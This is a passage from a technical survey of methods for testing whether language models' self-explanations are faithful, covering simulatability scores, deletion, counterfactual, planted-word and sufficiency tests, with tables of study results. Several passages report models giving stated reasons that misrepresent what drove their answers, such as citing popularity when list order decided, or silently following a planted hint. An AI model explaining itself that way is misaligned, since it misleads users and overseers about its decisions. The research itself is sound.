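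Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023), in *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, widened the search for contradictions and applied it to later systems. Their method added "not" and replaced words with opposites or unrelated nouns from a database of everyday facts. With the small version of WT5, it found contradictions for 12.9% of e-SNLI test examples, compared with 2.2% for the 2019 method. It took 40 minutes instead of ten days because it tried far fewer candidates. In one case, the model explained that "A dirt bike is a motorbike" and then, for a slightly different hypothesis, that it is not.

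NILE's explanations contradicted each other less often on e-SNLI, at 3.1%. Contradictions were rarer on CoS-E, at 0.4% for CAGE and just under 1% for WT5, although human raters thought WT5's explanations were better. So the explanations people find more convincing are not always more consistent with each other.

Jang and colleagues also added relevant facts to the input, for example that a dirt bike is a kind of motorcycle. This removed 58% of the contradictions they had found, but new ones appeared, and WT5's contradiction rate on e-SNLI fell only to 11.5%.

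Like the association tests, these searches used small models fine-tuned for a single task, so the rates cannot be applied to today's large language models. Jang and colleagues left out the 11-billion-parameter WT5 because they lacked the computing power. But the search needs only a model's outputs, so researchers could run it on much larger systems.

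## Does an explanation help an observer predict the model?

Someone who understands how a model decides should be able to predict its answers. Researchers can therefore test an explanation by showing it to an observer, a person or another model, and measuring how much the observer's predictions improve. They call this improvement simulatability. The test works for free-text rationales as well as highlights, because it doesn't require deleting anything from the input.

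In the simplest version, the observer predicts the answer that the explanation accompanies. If a classifier labels the invented Spielberg review positive, most people would guess that label from the review alone, so a correct guess doesn't show that the explanation helped. An explanation can also leak the label, meaning that it gives the answer away. With "This is a positive review", the guess would be trivial, but the observer would learn nothing about how the classifier works.

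### Adjusting for leakage

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* estimates that human explanations leak the label, meaning they give it away, in about 85% of CoS-E cases and 97% of e-SNLI cases. The paper doesn't treat this as a fault, because a good argument for an answer usually makes the answer obvious. It tests whether explanations still help an observer predict the model once leakage is taken into account.

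The researchers trained a copy of T5 to act as the observer. For each example, it predicted the explained model's answer from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. They sometimes hid the input or the explanation during training, so that the observer would be used to seeing only one of them. An example counts as leaking if the observer gets the answer right from the explanation alone. The effect of the explanation on one example is:

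gain = correct from input and explanation − correct from input alone

Each term is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one, so the gain is 1, 0 or −1. The leakage-adjusted score, LAS, averages the gain within each group and then averages the two results:

LAS = (average gain in leaking cases + average gain in non-leaking cases) / 2

Here is an invented set of ten examples:

| Cases | Number | Correct from input alone | Correct with explanation | Average gain |
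|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 8 | 6 | 8 | +0.25 |
| Non-leaking | 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.50 |
| All | 10 | 7 | 8 | +0.10 |

The plain gain is +0.10, but LAS is (0.25 − 0.50) / 2 = −0.125, because all the help came from explanations that gave the answer away, and one of the other two misled the observer.

Because leaking and non-leaking explanations are weighted equally, a small group of examples can determine half of the score. In e-SNLI, only about 300 of the roughly 10,000 human explanations in the test set don't leak. The definition of leakage is also crude. On a CoS-E question with three choices, an observer who learned nothing from the explanation would still guess right a third of the time, and the example would then count as leaking. The researchers also tried grading leakage by the observer's confidence, which typically changed the scores by less than a point.

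### What the adjusted scores showed

The table gives LAS in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, and the observer's accuracy when it saw both the input and the explanation. All the systems use T5. For the human explanations, the observer predicted the human label.

| Source of the explanation | LAS, SNLI | Accuracy, SNLI | LAS, CoS-E | Accuracy, CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 ± 2.0 | 98.4% | 14.7 ± 3.8 | 90.1% |
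| Explains every possible answer, then chooses (like NILE) | 6.7 ± 4.5 | 99.8% | 10.3 ± 3.4 | 88.5% |
| Explains first, then a second model answers (like CAGE) | 0.6 ± 0.9 | 93.9% | 3.8 ± 1.8 | 82.2% |
| One model, explains its own answer (like WT5) | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 99.97% | −1.3 ± 4.0 | 92.3% |
| One model, explains without seeing its answer | −15.8 ± 1.8 | 93.7% | −7.1 ± 3.6 | 81.1% |

The system that explained every possible answer did about as well as people on both datasets. On CoS-E, the observer was most accurate with explanations from the model resembling WT5, but that model's LAS was close to zero, apparently because its explanations revealed the answer and little else.

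Systems that already had an answer when they wrote the explanation scored better than those that didn't. This is a reason for caution, because a justification invented to fit an answer can score well on this test, as it could on the noise and word-importance tests.

Three of the researchers checked the T5 observer by taking its place for 600 examples. T5 detected leakage reasonably well, agreeing with them in 468 cases, but it was a rough substitute for a human observer, since they agreed about the gain in only 351. Of the 159 explanations that had helped T5, 50 also helped the researchers and 104 made no difference to them, often because a person could already guess the answer from the input.

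Crowdworkers also rated explanations on a five-point scale. Their ratings were only weakly related to LAS, and the best predictor of a rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. In a regression, leakage raised the expected rating by 0.21 points on CoS-E and 0.27 on SNLI. A developer who trained a model to get high ratings from such raters would partly be rewarding it for leaking its answer in its explanations.

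### Predicting answers to new inputs

Another way to deal with leakage is to have people predict the model's answer to a different input. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's behavior on inputs they had not seen. It compared their predictions before and after they saw explanations to measure how much the explanations helped. The study did not cover free-text rationales. Later papers build on it to test what they call counterfactual simulatability, which is whether an observer who has seen an input, the model's answer and an explanation can predict the model's answer to an altered input.

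In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Chen, Zhong and colleagues applied this test to free-text explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In one case, GPT-4 agreed that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to agree that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered "no" when asked. An explanation that only restates the original answer does not help the observer predict other answers, because the observer already knows the original one.

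For each explanation, language models wrote ten follow-up questions. People then judged whether the explanation, together with the original question and answer, implied an answer to each one. The researchers dropped the questions with no implied answer and scored the rest:

precision = follow-ups where the model gives the implied answer / follow-ups with an implied answer

If an explanation implies an answer to six of ten follow-up questions and the model gives that answer for five of them, precision is 5/6, or 83%. Generality is a separate score that measures how varied those six questions are. "All birds can fly" implies answers to more questions than "eagles can fly", but it is false, and a model is unlikely to act on it consistently.

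On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, precision ranged from 77% to 84%, compared with 50% for guessing. When Chen and colleagues made a model argue for the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect a bad explanation. The correlation between an explanation's precision and how plausible people found it was only 0.02, whereas the raters' plausibility judgments had a correlation of 0.38 with one another.

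However, precision has no baseline. An observer who knows that GPT-4 is usually right could predict many of its answers without an explanation, so at 80% precision the explanations might have helped a lot or hardly at all. Precision also covers only the follow-up questions whose answers the explanation implies, which were about 59% of those generated for StrategyQA.

### How much recent models' explanations add

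Mayne and colleagues combined the altered inputs with the baseline from *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. Their observers predict a model's answer to a new input, once with only its original answer and once with its explanation as well. Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

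For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. They could have added at most 27.5 points, so NSG is 9.55 / 27.5, or about 35%. A score of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative score would mean the explanations misled the observers.

The models made yes-or-no decisions about short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee is likely to quit. The altered inputs were real records from the same dataset that differed from the original profile in at most two features. Mayne and colleagues used real records because edits written by a language model can be incoherent, for example by describing a medically impossible patient. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of profiles from seven datasets. Five language models served as observers, and four of them were also among the 18 tested. The table shows five of the 18 tested models.

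| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

The first two rows contain the lowest and highest scores in the study. Very small models gave poor explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not consistently give better ones.

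Part of the gap to 100% arises because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs, which no observer can predict perfectly, regardless of the explanations. For Qwen 3 32B, this variation alone capped the score at 77.8%, while the score with its explanations was 35.6%.

The averages also obscure cases where the explanation was misleading. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car continue, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. In about 8% of cases, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading GPT-5.2's explanation. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, with an average NSG of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diagnosing diabetes. All four Gemma models scored below zero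 on the dilemmas.

A plausible explanation might help an observer predict a model even if it had no connection to that model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with an explanation from a different family's model that had given the same answer.

| Explained models | NSG, own explanations | NSG, another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
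| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanations helped observers predict it more than other models' explanations did. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But other models' explanations still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so observers learned mostly how a capable model might justify the answer, and little that was specific to the model that gave it. An explanation can help observers predict a model even if it doesn't describe how the model decided.

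### A study that found no gain

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reported a much less encouraging result in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They collected surprising behavior from models' replies to real users, then had an AI agent look for the cause by editing the prompt and rerunning the model. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code defining the function randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range of outputs in 26 of 30 runs. After the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only one of 30.

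An observer saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would substantially change how often the behavior occurred. The correct answer was "yes" if the rate changed by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if it changed by 15 or less. The edits that made little difference were hard to recognize, because the agent had tried them as promising candidates.

The paper's main negative result is that none of the tools for reading a model's internal activity helped the observers. In a further experiment, Karvonen and colleagues asked two Qwen models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, why they had behaved as they did. The models' explanations did not improve the predictions of any of five observers, which ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8.

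One of their examples shows how a sensible explanation can mislead. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, and it always picked *Phineas and Ferb*. Its written reasoning cited the show's popularity. But the show was first in the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only four of 30 runs. An observer who believed the stated reason would have expected the order not to matter.

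Training the models on the agent's findings produced more detailed explanations, which helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones' predictions worse, because the explanations were often confident and wrong about which edits would matter. Training the models to answer yes or no about each edit worked better, and they then predicted about as well as Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversation. But a different model trained on the same data did equally well, so this result gives no sign of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues inferred, though their test compared explanations rather than trained predictors.

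### What people gain from explanations

All the observers in these two studies were language models. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) also tested 28 people. Participants saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question. They made predictions before and after seeing the explanation, as in Hase and Bansal's study. Like Chen and colleagues, Hong and Roth used StrategyQA.

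With the explanations, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is 14 more correct predictions out of 700. An increase this small could easily be chance in a sample of this size. The explanations clearly made people more confident in their predictions, raising average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct guess.

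Hong and Roth found far larger gains when language models made the predictions. Averaged over conditions, accuracy rose by about 30 points for the weaker observer and 15 for the stronger one. These observers could decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from answering more often. The weaker one started at 40.5% on one type of question, below the 50% expected from random guessing. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so a large gain for a language model is poor evidence that people would benefit.

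### Which kind of explanation helps most?

Because simulatability depends only on the observer's predictions, researchers can use it to compare very different kinds of explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) used it to compare self-explanations with feature attributions, which rank parts of an input by how much changing them affects the output. Hong and Roth turned the rankings into text such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences", followed by the top-ranked sentence from the input.

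Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important words | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
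| Most important sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Important parts of the text, rewritten fluently by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's explanation after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Quoting the sentence measured as most important helped observers predict these models' answers much more than listing important words did. Explanations that quoted the sentence were awkward, but rewriting them fluently removed most of the benefit. Explanations that the models wrote after answering also helped less than the quoted sentence.

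The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret. Neither Chen and colleagues nor the January study found a clear difference between reasoning written before an answer and explanations written after it. In an example from the June study, the follow-up question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The model's reasoning for the original question includes a remark that the passage doesn't mention this office, which also answers the follow-up. Changing the question prevents leakage of the original answer, but an explanation can still contain the answer to the new one. Sorting the cases into leaking and non-leaking, as LAS does, would show how much this matters.

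Hong and Roth tested whether the reasoning was specific to the model that wrote it. Llama 3's reasoning added 24.0 points when GPT-5-mini predicted Llama 3, and an average of 18.2 points when it predicted the other two models. As in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, most of the information was not specific to one model.

### Training models to be predictable from their reasoning

Developers can also train models to write explanations that score higher with observers. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* made an early attempt, rewarding T5 models when the observer could predict their answer from the input and explanation together, and penalizing them when the observer could predict it from the explanation alone. For the model resembling WT5, this training cut leakage on CoS-E from 85.6% to 75.2%. But only one of the four changes in LAS was statistically significant, and the model with that change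 still had a negative score.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, returned to the idea with much larger models, of up to 235 billion parameters. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Their method works as follows:

1. Make an altered version of each question.
2. Have the model answer both versions, and keep its reasoning for the original.
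3. Ask an observer to predict the model's answer to the altered version, once with this reasoning and once without.
4. If the observer gets it wrong despite the reasoning, have the model rewrite its reasoning until the observer gets it right, for up to ten attempts.
5. Train the model towards reasoning that led to correct predictions and away from reasoning that didn't.

Training gives extra weight to cases where the reasoning changed the observer's prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The gain in LAS is also based on comparing the observer's predictions with and without the reasoning. Training doesn't need a penalty for restating the answer, because the observer has to predict a different answer.

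In one set of experiments, the original question contained a planted cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer, and the altered version left it out. The model could still follow the cue, but training rewarded it for admitting that it had. On SNLI, the share of influenced answers the observer could identify from the reasoning rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Across these experiments, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms improved by about 35 points.

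With more general alterations, such as asking for the least instead of the most, the observer's accuracy rose by only about two points. On two of four datasets, the observer would have improved as much without reading the reasoning, because the model's answers had become more consistent. Hase and Potts also found that training on planted cues did not carry over to general alterations. The models had learned to disclose a particular kind of influence, which is useful for monitoring that influence but is a much narrower ability than explaining themselves.

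### Why the results disagree

The studies used different tasks, observers and ways of altering the inputs. The table shows how much self-explanations changed the observers' accuracy.

| Study | Task | New input | Observer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayne and colleagues | Two-way decisions about short profiles | A real record that differs in at most two features | Five language models | +3.8 to +10.8 points |
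| Karvonen and colleagues | Surprising behavior in conversations | An edit that tests a suspected cause | Five language models | No improvement |
| Hong and Roth, January | Yes/no questions of fact | A related question | 28 people | +2 points |
| Hong and Roth, January | The same | The same | Two language models | About +15 and +30 points |
| Hong and Roth, June | Questions about a passage | Another question about the passage | GPT-5-mini | +3 to +4 points for explanations after the answer, +18 to +24 for reasoning before it |

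The task probably explains most of the difference between the first two rows. A patient profile lists a handful of features, and the altered profile changes one or two of them. An explanation of the diagnosis will usually name some of the profile's features. In a long conversation, almost any detail could have caused the behavior, and Karvonen and colleagues deliberately picked behavior that was hard to anticipate. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Its explanations added eight points in the profile study and nothing in the conversation study, although only the profile study let it reason before answering.

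Even when the task stays the same, the choice of altered inputs affects how much explanations help. In the January study, explanations raised people's accuracy by six points when the follow-up question added supporting facts, but lowered it by two points when GPT-3.5 had written the follow-up. In the study of conversations, half of the proposed edits were plausible causes that turned out to be wrong. An explanation that only lists plausible causes cannot help an observer tell the wrong causes from the real ones, but it could still help when the edits are random.

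Stronger observers generally gain less from explanations because they predict better to begin with. In Mayne and colleagues' study, explanations added 11 or 12 points for the three weaker observers and about five for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The difference remains after normalizing with the NSG formula, which puts the gain at about 34% for the weakest observer and 23% for the strongest. Without explanations, the weaker observers also predicted far too many changes. One predicted a change in 39% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations cut this to 20%. Some of their gain therefore came from correcting a tendency that a better observer would have had to a lesser degree.

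Observer strength cannot account for the null result, however, because ordinary self-explanations did not help even the weakest observer in that study. Observer strength does affect how scores compare over time. If next year's observers gain less from the same explanations, it will be because they need them less, since the explanations will be as faithful as before.

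## Do deletion and sufficiency tests work on what large language models say about themselves?

When a model attributes its answer to particular words, an experimenter can delete those words and ask the question again. ERASER's comprehensiveness score works this way, but it needs the model's probabilities, and many chat models give outsiders only text. Chat models may also refuse to choose between "positive" and "negative" once important words are missing. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) describes an earlier attempt to work around the missing probabilities by asking ChatGPT to state its confidence and score each word's importance. Those scores were poorly calibrated, so the differences between them meant little.

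### Deleting the words a model names

Madsen and colleagues made use of the refusals. For film reviews, their test works as follows:

1. Ask the model whether a review is positive, negative, neutral or "unknown".
2. Ask it to list the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined".
3. Replace those words in the review with a marker meaning "redacted".
4. Open a new chat session and repeat the question from step 1 in the same wording. The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the review.

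They also tried two other kinds of explanation. In one, the model redacts the review itself, and in the other, it writes a counterfactual, a lightly edited text that should get the opposite answer. For example, Llama 2 rejected a candidate for a software job, then changed "Bachelor in Biology" on the résumé to "BSc in CS". In a new session, it accepted the edited résumé, so the counterfactual passed. In the same session, the model might have changed its answer only because it had been asked for a text that would get the opposite one.

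Madsen and colleagues tested five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks used film reviews, two sets of questions about short stories, and pairs of texts where the model had to decide whether one followed from the other. No kind of explanation worked for every model and task. The largest Llama 2 model wrote reliable counterfactuals only for film reviews, and its word lists passed consistently only on the text pairs and the simpler set of stories. On film reviews, word lists worked best for Mistral, and redaction worked best for the larger Falcon model. The researchers conclude that people should not trust self-explanations in general.

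The researchers acknowledge that a failure is less informative than a success, because another prompt might have produced a better explanation. The test is also strict. If a model lists "enjoyed every minute" for the invented Spielberg review but leaves out "happily", it may still answer "positive" after the redaction and fail the test, even though the listed phrase affected its answer. A model that redacted the whole review would pass, although the researchers did not see models do this.

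Texts full of redaction markers are also unusual inputs. Madsen and colleagues argue that the markers weren't a problem, since results were similar when the model inserted them itself. But the prompt mentions redacted words and includes "unknown" as a possible answer, which may encourage a model to answer "unknown". Redacting the same number of randomly chosen words would show how often that happens.

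Madsen and colleagues also varied whether the prompt asked what "you" or "a human" would classify the sentiment as. They expected the difference to matter if models could draw on knowledge of themselves, but it had little effect for the largest Llama 2 model. We would expect this result if the model was describing how anyone would judge the review. They point out that such explanations can still pass if the model imitates people well both when it classifies and when it explains.

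### Plausible explanations that fail

In *Mind the Gap*, Randl and colleagues (2025) tested highlights and counterfactuals from models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks, some objective and some subjective. The self-explanations largely matched human judgment but did not fully reflect how the models reached their answers. Some counterfactuals did not change the answer of the model that wrote them.

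Running the model once more is enough to catch a failed counterfactual, so a user could ask for several and keep only those that work. But a counterfactual that works may still reveal little about the original decision. Replacing the Spielberg review with "I hated this film" would change the label without showing whether the director's name had mattered.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that each doubling in parameter count went with a 12-point rise in the share of a model's counterfactuals that changed its answer. Larger models' edits also overlapped more with the words people had marked as important. The improvement could therefore come from better self-knowledge, or from a better grasp of which words would change any reader's answer.

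### Do computed highlights do better?

Feature attribution methods such as LIME calculate which words matter instead of asking the model. Researchers disagree about whether calculated highlights are more faithful than those a model gives when prompted. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) found no advantage for calculated highlights, but Kamp and colleagues cite another 2024 study that found them more faithful.

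In the study that found no advantage, human highlights also did well on the faithfulness tests. The annotators knew nothing about the model, so a highlight can evidently pass just by marking good evidence for the label. The study concludes that the models' highlights probably did well for the same reason, by mimicking human assessment. For subjective tasks, the prompted highlights did not reliably agree with the computed ones.

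Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, got clearer results on a narrower task: deciding whether two records, such as listings for a book on two websites, describe the same thing. Across three models and ten datasets, self-explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. Computed explanations were much more trustworthy, but they required too much computation to be practical because each decision took many runs of the model. The researchers therefore used the self-explanation as a first guess about where to look, then refined it with the computed method. This reduced the computation by up to a factor of ten with comparable quality.

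The comparison may favor computed explanations, since many of the methods that compute them alter the input and record the effect, much as the tests do. Still, the hybrid method is a sensible use of self-explanations because it treats them as hypotheses to check.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests such hypotheses more closely. Models pick their top three factors from a fixed list of feature names, so the researchers don't have to interpret vague reasons. To measure how sufficient a factor is, they keep it, remove the other changeable information and count how often the answer stays the same. They also test how necessary each factor is. The models' rankings agreed only partly with either measure, and the three factors they cited were not reliably the three strongest.

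Counting how often an answer stays the same after a deletion also helps separate the deletion's effect from chance differences between runs. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the explanations can vary between identical runs too.

### Planting a word and looking for it in the explanation

Free-text explanations often contain no list of words to delete, so Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, added a word to the input instead. Suppose a model labels the Spielberg review positive, but switches to negative when the experimenter inserts "supposedly" before "enjoyed" in "I enjoyed every minute". If the new explanation cites the thin plot and does not include "supposedly", it fails the test because it leaves out the word that changed the label.

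Atanasova and colleagues chose the words to insert both at random and with an editor, a separate model trained to find insertions that change the answer. The editor's highest success rate was on CoS-E, where it found insertions that exposed unfaithful explanations for 46.4% of examples. Combining the two methods raised the highest rate to 59.0%. When an inserted word changed the answer, the explanation was more likely to omit that word if it had been chosen at random than if the editor had chosen it. The researchers suspect this is because the random words were rare in the dataset.

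The percentages therefore depend on how hard someone searches and which words they try, so they do not estimate how many explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use. Omitting the inserted word also doesn't always make an explanation unfaithful. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuroFaith* that after an insertion the model may base its new answer on another part of the text. "Supposedly" might lead the model to give the thin plot more weight, and an explanation about the plot would then be partly right. An explanation could also convey the word's meaning by calling the reviewer sarcastic, which a search for the exact word would miss. An explanation that repeats the whole review, however, would always pass.

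Later versions deal with some of these problems. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a GPT model to write 20 insertions per example, adding an adjective to a noun or an adverb to a verb, so that the altered texts remain coherent. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tests concepts instead of single words. A person's sex, for instance, may be evident from a name, a title and several pronouns, so changing one pronoun could have no effect even if the person's sex strongly affects the model's answer. The paper compares the concepts that most affect a model's answers with those its explanations imply were influential. This can show what kind of influence the explanations leave out, and how often.

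FaithLM, a method from 2024, adds a whole statement to the input, a "contrary hint" that contradicts the model's explanation. It treats a change of answer as evidence that the explanation was faithful. But models often follow suggestions in a prompt. Adding "the reviewer did not enjoy the film" may change the answer because it is new information, whether or not the reviewer's enjoyment affected the original answer.

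### Extending sufficiency to free text

Atanasova and colleagues also built new inputs from the explanation alone to see whether the model would give the same answer. The explanation "Snowboarding is done outside" could become the premise "A man is snowboarding" and the hypothesis "A man is outside". If the model labeled the original pair "entailment", it should give the new pair that label too. This is a sufficiency test for free text, but it relies on explanations that are easy to convert into inputs.

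Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, developed a version for explanations of any form. They start from a definition of sufficiency for highlights that differs from ERASER's. Instead of running the model on the highlighted words alone, imagine every other text that contains the same words in the same places, and average the model's answers over those texts. The highlight is sufficient if the average matches the answer to the original. For a free-text explanation, the relevant texts are the other inputs that could have the same explanation:

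P(answer | explanation) = Σ P(answer | input) × P(input | explanation)

The explanation is sufficient if this sum equals P(answer | original input). The last factor in the sum, the probability of each input given the explanation, is the difficult part because someone has to decide which other inputs to consider and how likely each one is.

Suppose a model relies partly on the director's name. It gives the Spielberg review a 0.90 probability of being positive and explains, "The reviewer enjoyed the film and wants to see it again." Suppose it gives any review that fits this explanation 0.90 if Spielberg directed the film and 0.60 otherwise. In a collection of reviews of Spielberg's films, the average is 0.90, so the explanation is sufficient. In a general collection where one fitting review in ten is about a Spielberg film, the average is much lower:

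0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.63

The explanation is now insufficient, although neither it nor the model has changed. Nguyen and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the model's output varies among inputs that share an explanation. A sufficiency score therefore means little unless the researcher also states which inputs it covers.

Their solution is to let the model supply the inputs. They call the result self-consistent sufficiency, or SCSuff, and measure it in five steps:

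1. The model answers the original input.
2. It explains the answer.
3. It receives the explanation and writes alternative inputs that fit it.
4. It answers each alternative input as an ordinary task.
5. The researchers compare the distribution of these answers with the distribution for the original input.

Here is an invented example with four alternative reviews:

| Review written from the explanation | Probability of "positive" |
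|---|---|
| "Spielberg at his most charming. I'm going again on Friday." | 0.90 |
| "Great fun, and worth a second viewing." | 0.62 |
| "I laughed all the way through and would gladly watch it again." | 0.60 |
| "A lovely evening out. I've already booked another ticket." | 0.58 |

The average is 0.675, compared with 0.90 for the original. SCSuff compares the distributions using a measure from information theory. One such measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions match and about 0.14 here. If the explanation had included the director's name, all four reviews would probably have been about Spielberg films, the average would have been close to 0.90 and the divergence close to zero. The score can therefore expose a missing reason that nobody suspected in advance, whereas a planted-word test finds only the influences that the experimenter thinks of planting.

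This method also avoids the broken fragments that made ERASER's scores hard to interpret, because the model reads complete texts. These texts are still artificial, and a model may write reviews that are stereotyped or do not really fit the explanation.

Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient, whether the model wrote them after its answer or as reasoning before it. They describe the setting as favorable, since the model chooses the inputs based on its own expectations. Where a planted-cue test was possible, its results matched SCSuff's. The scores were only weakly related to a model's size, its accuracy or how uncertain its answers were. An earlier abstract of the work, *Sufficiency is Relative*, reported no correlation. The model's internal activity at the last token could also be used to distinguish the highest-scoring explanations from the lowest-scoring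 ones, which might eventually help developers detect bad explanations with little computation.

An insufficient explanation may still be true. It may only leave out the question, as the CoS-E explanation about eating a hamburger with friends does. A model could write many other questions that fit such an explanation and answer them differently.

Label leakage is the opposite problem. Given the explanation "This is a positive review", a model would write positive reviews and label them positive, so the explanation would score well even though it gives no reason. A poor SCSuff score is therefore better evidence that an explanation is missing something than a good score is that it is informative.

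Other researchers use "sufficiency" differently. *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) uses a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters to test whether explanations of science questions are sufficient. This can show how useful an explanation is to another model, but not whether the model that gave it relied on it.

### Comparing explanations with internal activity

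All these tests use only the model's inputs and outputs. An alternative is to calculate which input words influenced the answer and which influenced the explanation, then check whether they match, as Wiegreffe and colleagues did with T5. *Towards Large Language Models with Self-Consistent Natural Language Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a prompt in which "NLP" influenced the answer most, so an explanation influenced mainly by "best" would count as inconsistent. But this method measures which words influenced the explanation, not whether it is true. The explanations "The reviewer enjoyed Spielberg's film" and "Spielberg's name made no difference" could both depend heavily on the word "Spielberg".

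NeuroFaith, a method by Bhan and colleagues, checks whether the content of a model's explanation also appears in its internal states. They tested it on two-step questions, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The model should first identify Ingmar Bergman and then recall that he was Swedish. Another language model extracts the name of the intermediate person or thing from the explanation, and a tool called Patchscopes translates the internal states into words. The explanation counts as faithful if the name appears in the translation of at least one of the states examined.

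| Model | Questions answered correctly | Faithful explanations, right answers | Faithful explanations, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 7.1% | 48.4% | 57.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.6% | 60.8% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 22.3% | 68.8% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.2% | 51.1% | 32.6% |

For nearly a third of the largest model's right answers, the tool found no trace of the intermediate step given in the explanation. The model may have taken a shortcut, such as associating *Persona* directly with Sweden, or the tool may have missed Bergman's name. Even when the tool finds the name, the model may have represented Bergman without using him to reach the answer. Another version of NeuroFaith, for classification, addresses this last problem more directly by estimating how much a concept influences the output.

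Bhan and colleagues also trained a simple detector to recognize unfaithful explanations from the model's internal activity, and made explanations more faithful by altering that activity. Both results rely on the same definition of faithfulness, so any errors in that definition affect them too.

### Do the measures agree?

The tests give different impressions of whether larger models explain themselves better.

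| Test | Relationship with model size |
|---|---|
| Deleting or redacting words (Madsen and colleagues) | Generally better with size, with exceptions in the Falcon family |
| Writing a counterfactual (*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*) | 12 points better per doubling |
| SCSuff (Nguyen and colleagues) | Weak |

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) likewise reports that larger models did better on a later version of the planted-word test, across 75 models from 13 families. The studies used different models and tasks, which could account for some of the disagreement. The tests also measure different things. A model needs editing skill to write a successful counterfactual, but it can do so without a complete account of its original answer. An explanation scores worse on SCSuff if it leaves out anything that would change the answer in the alternative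 inputs, so a model could easily improve at the editing task without improving on SCSuff.

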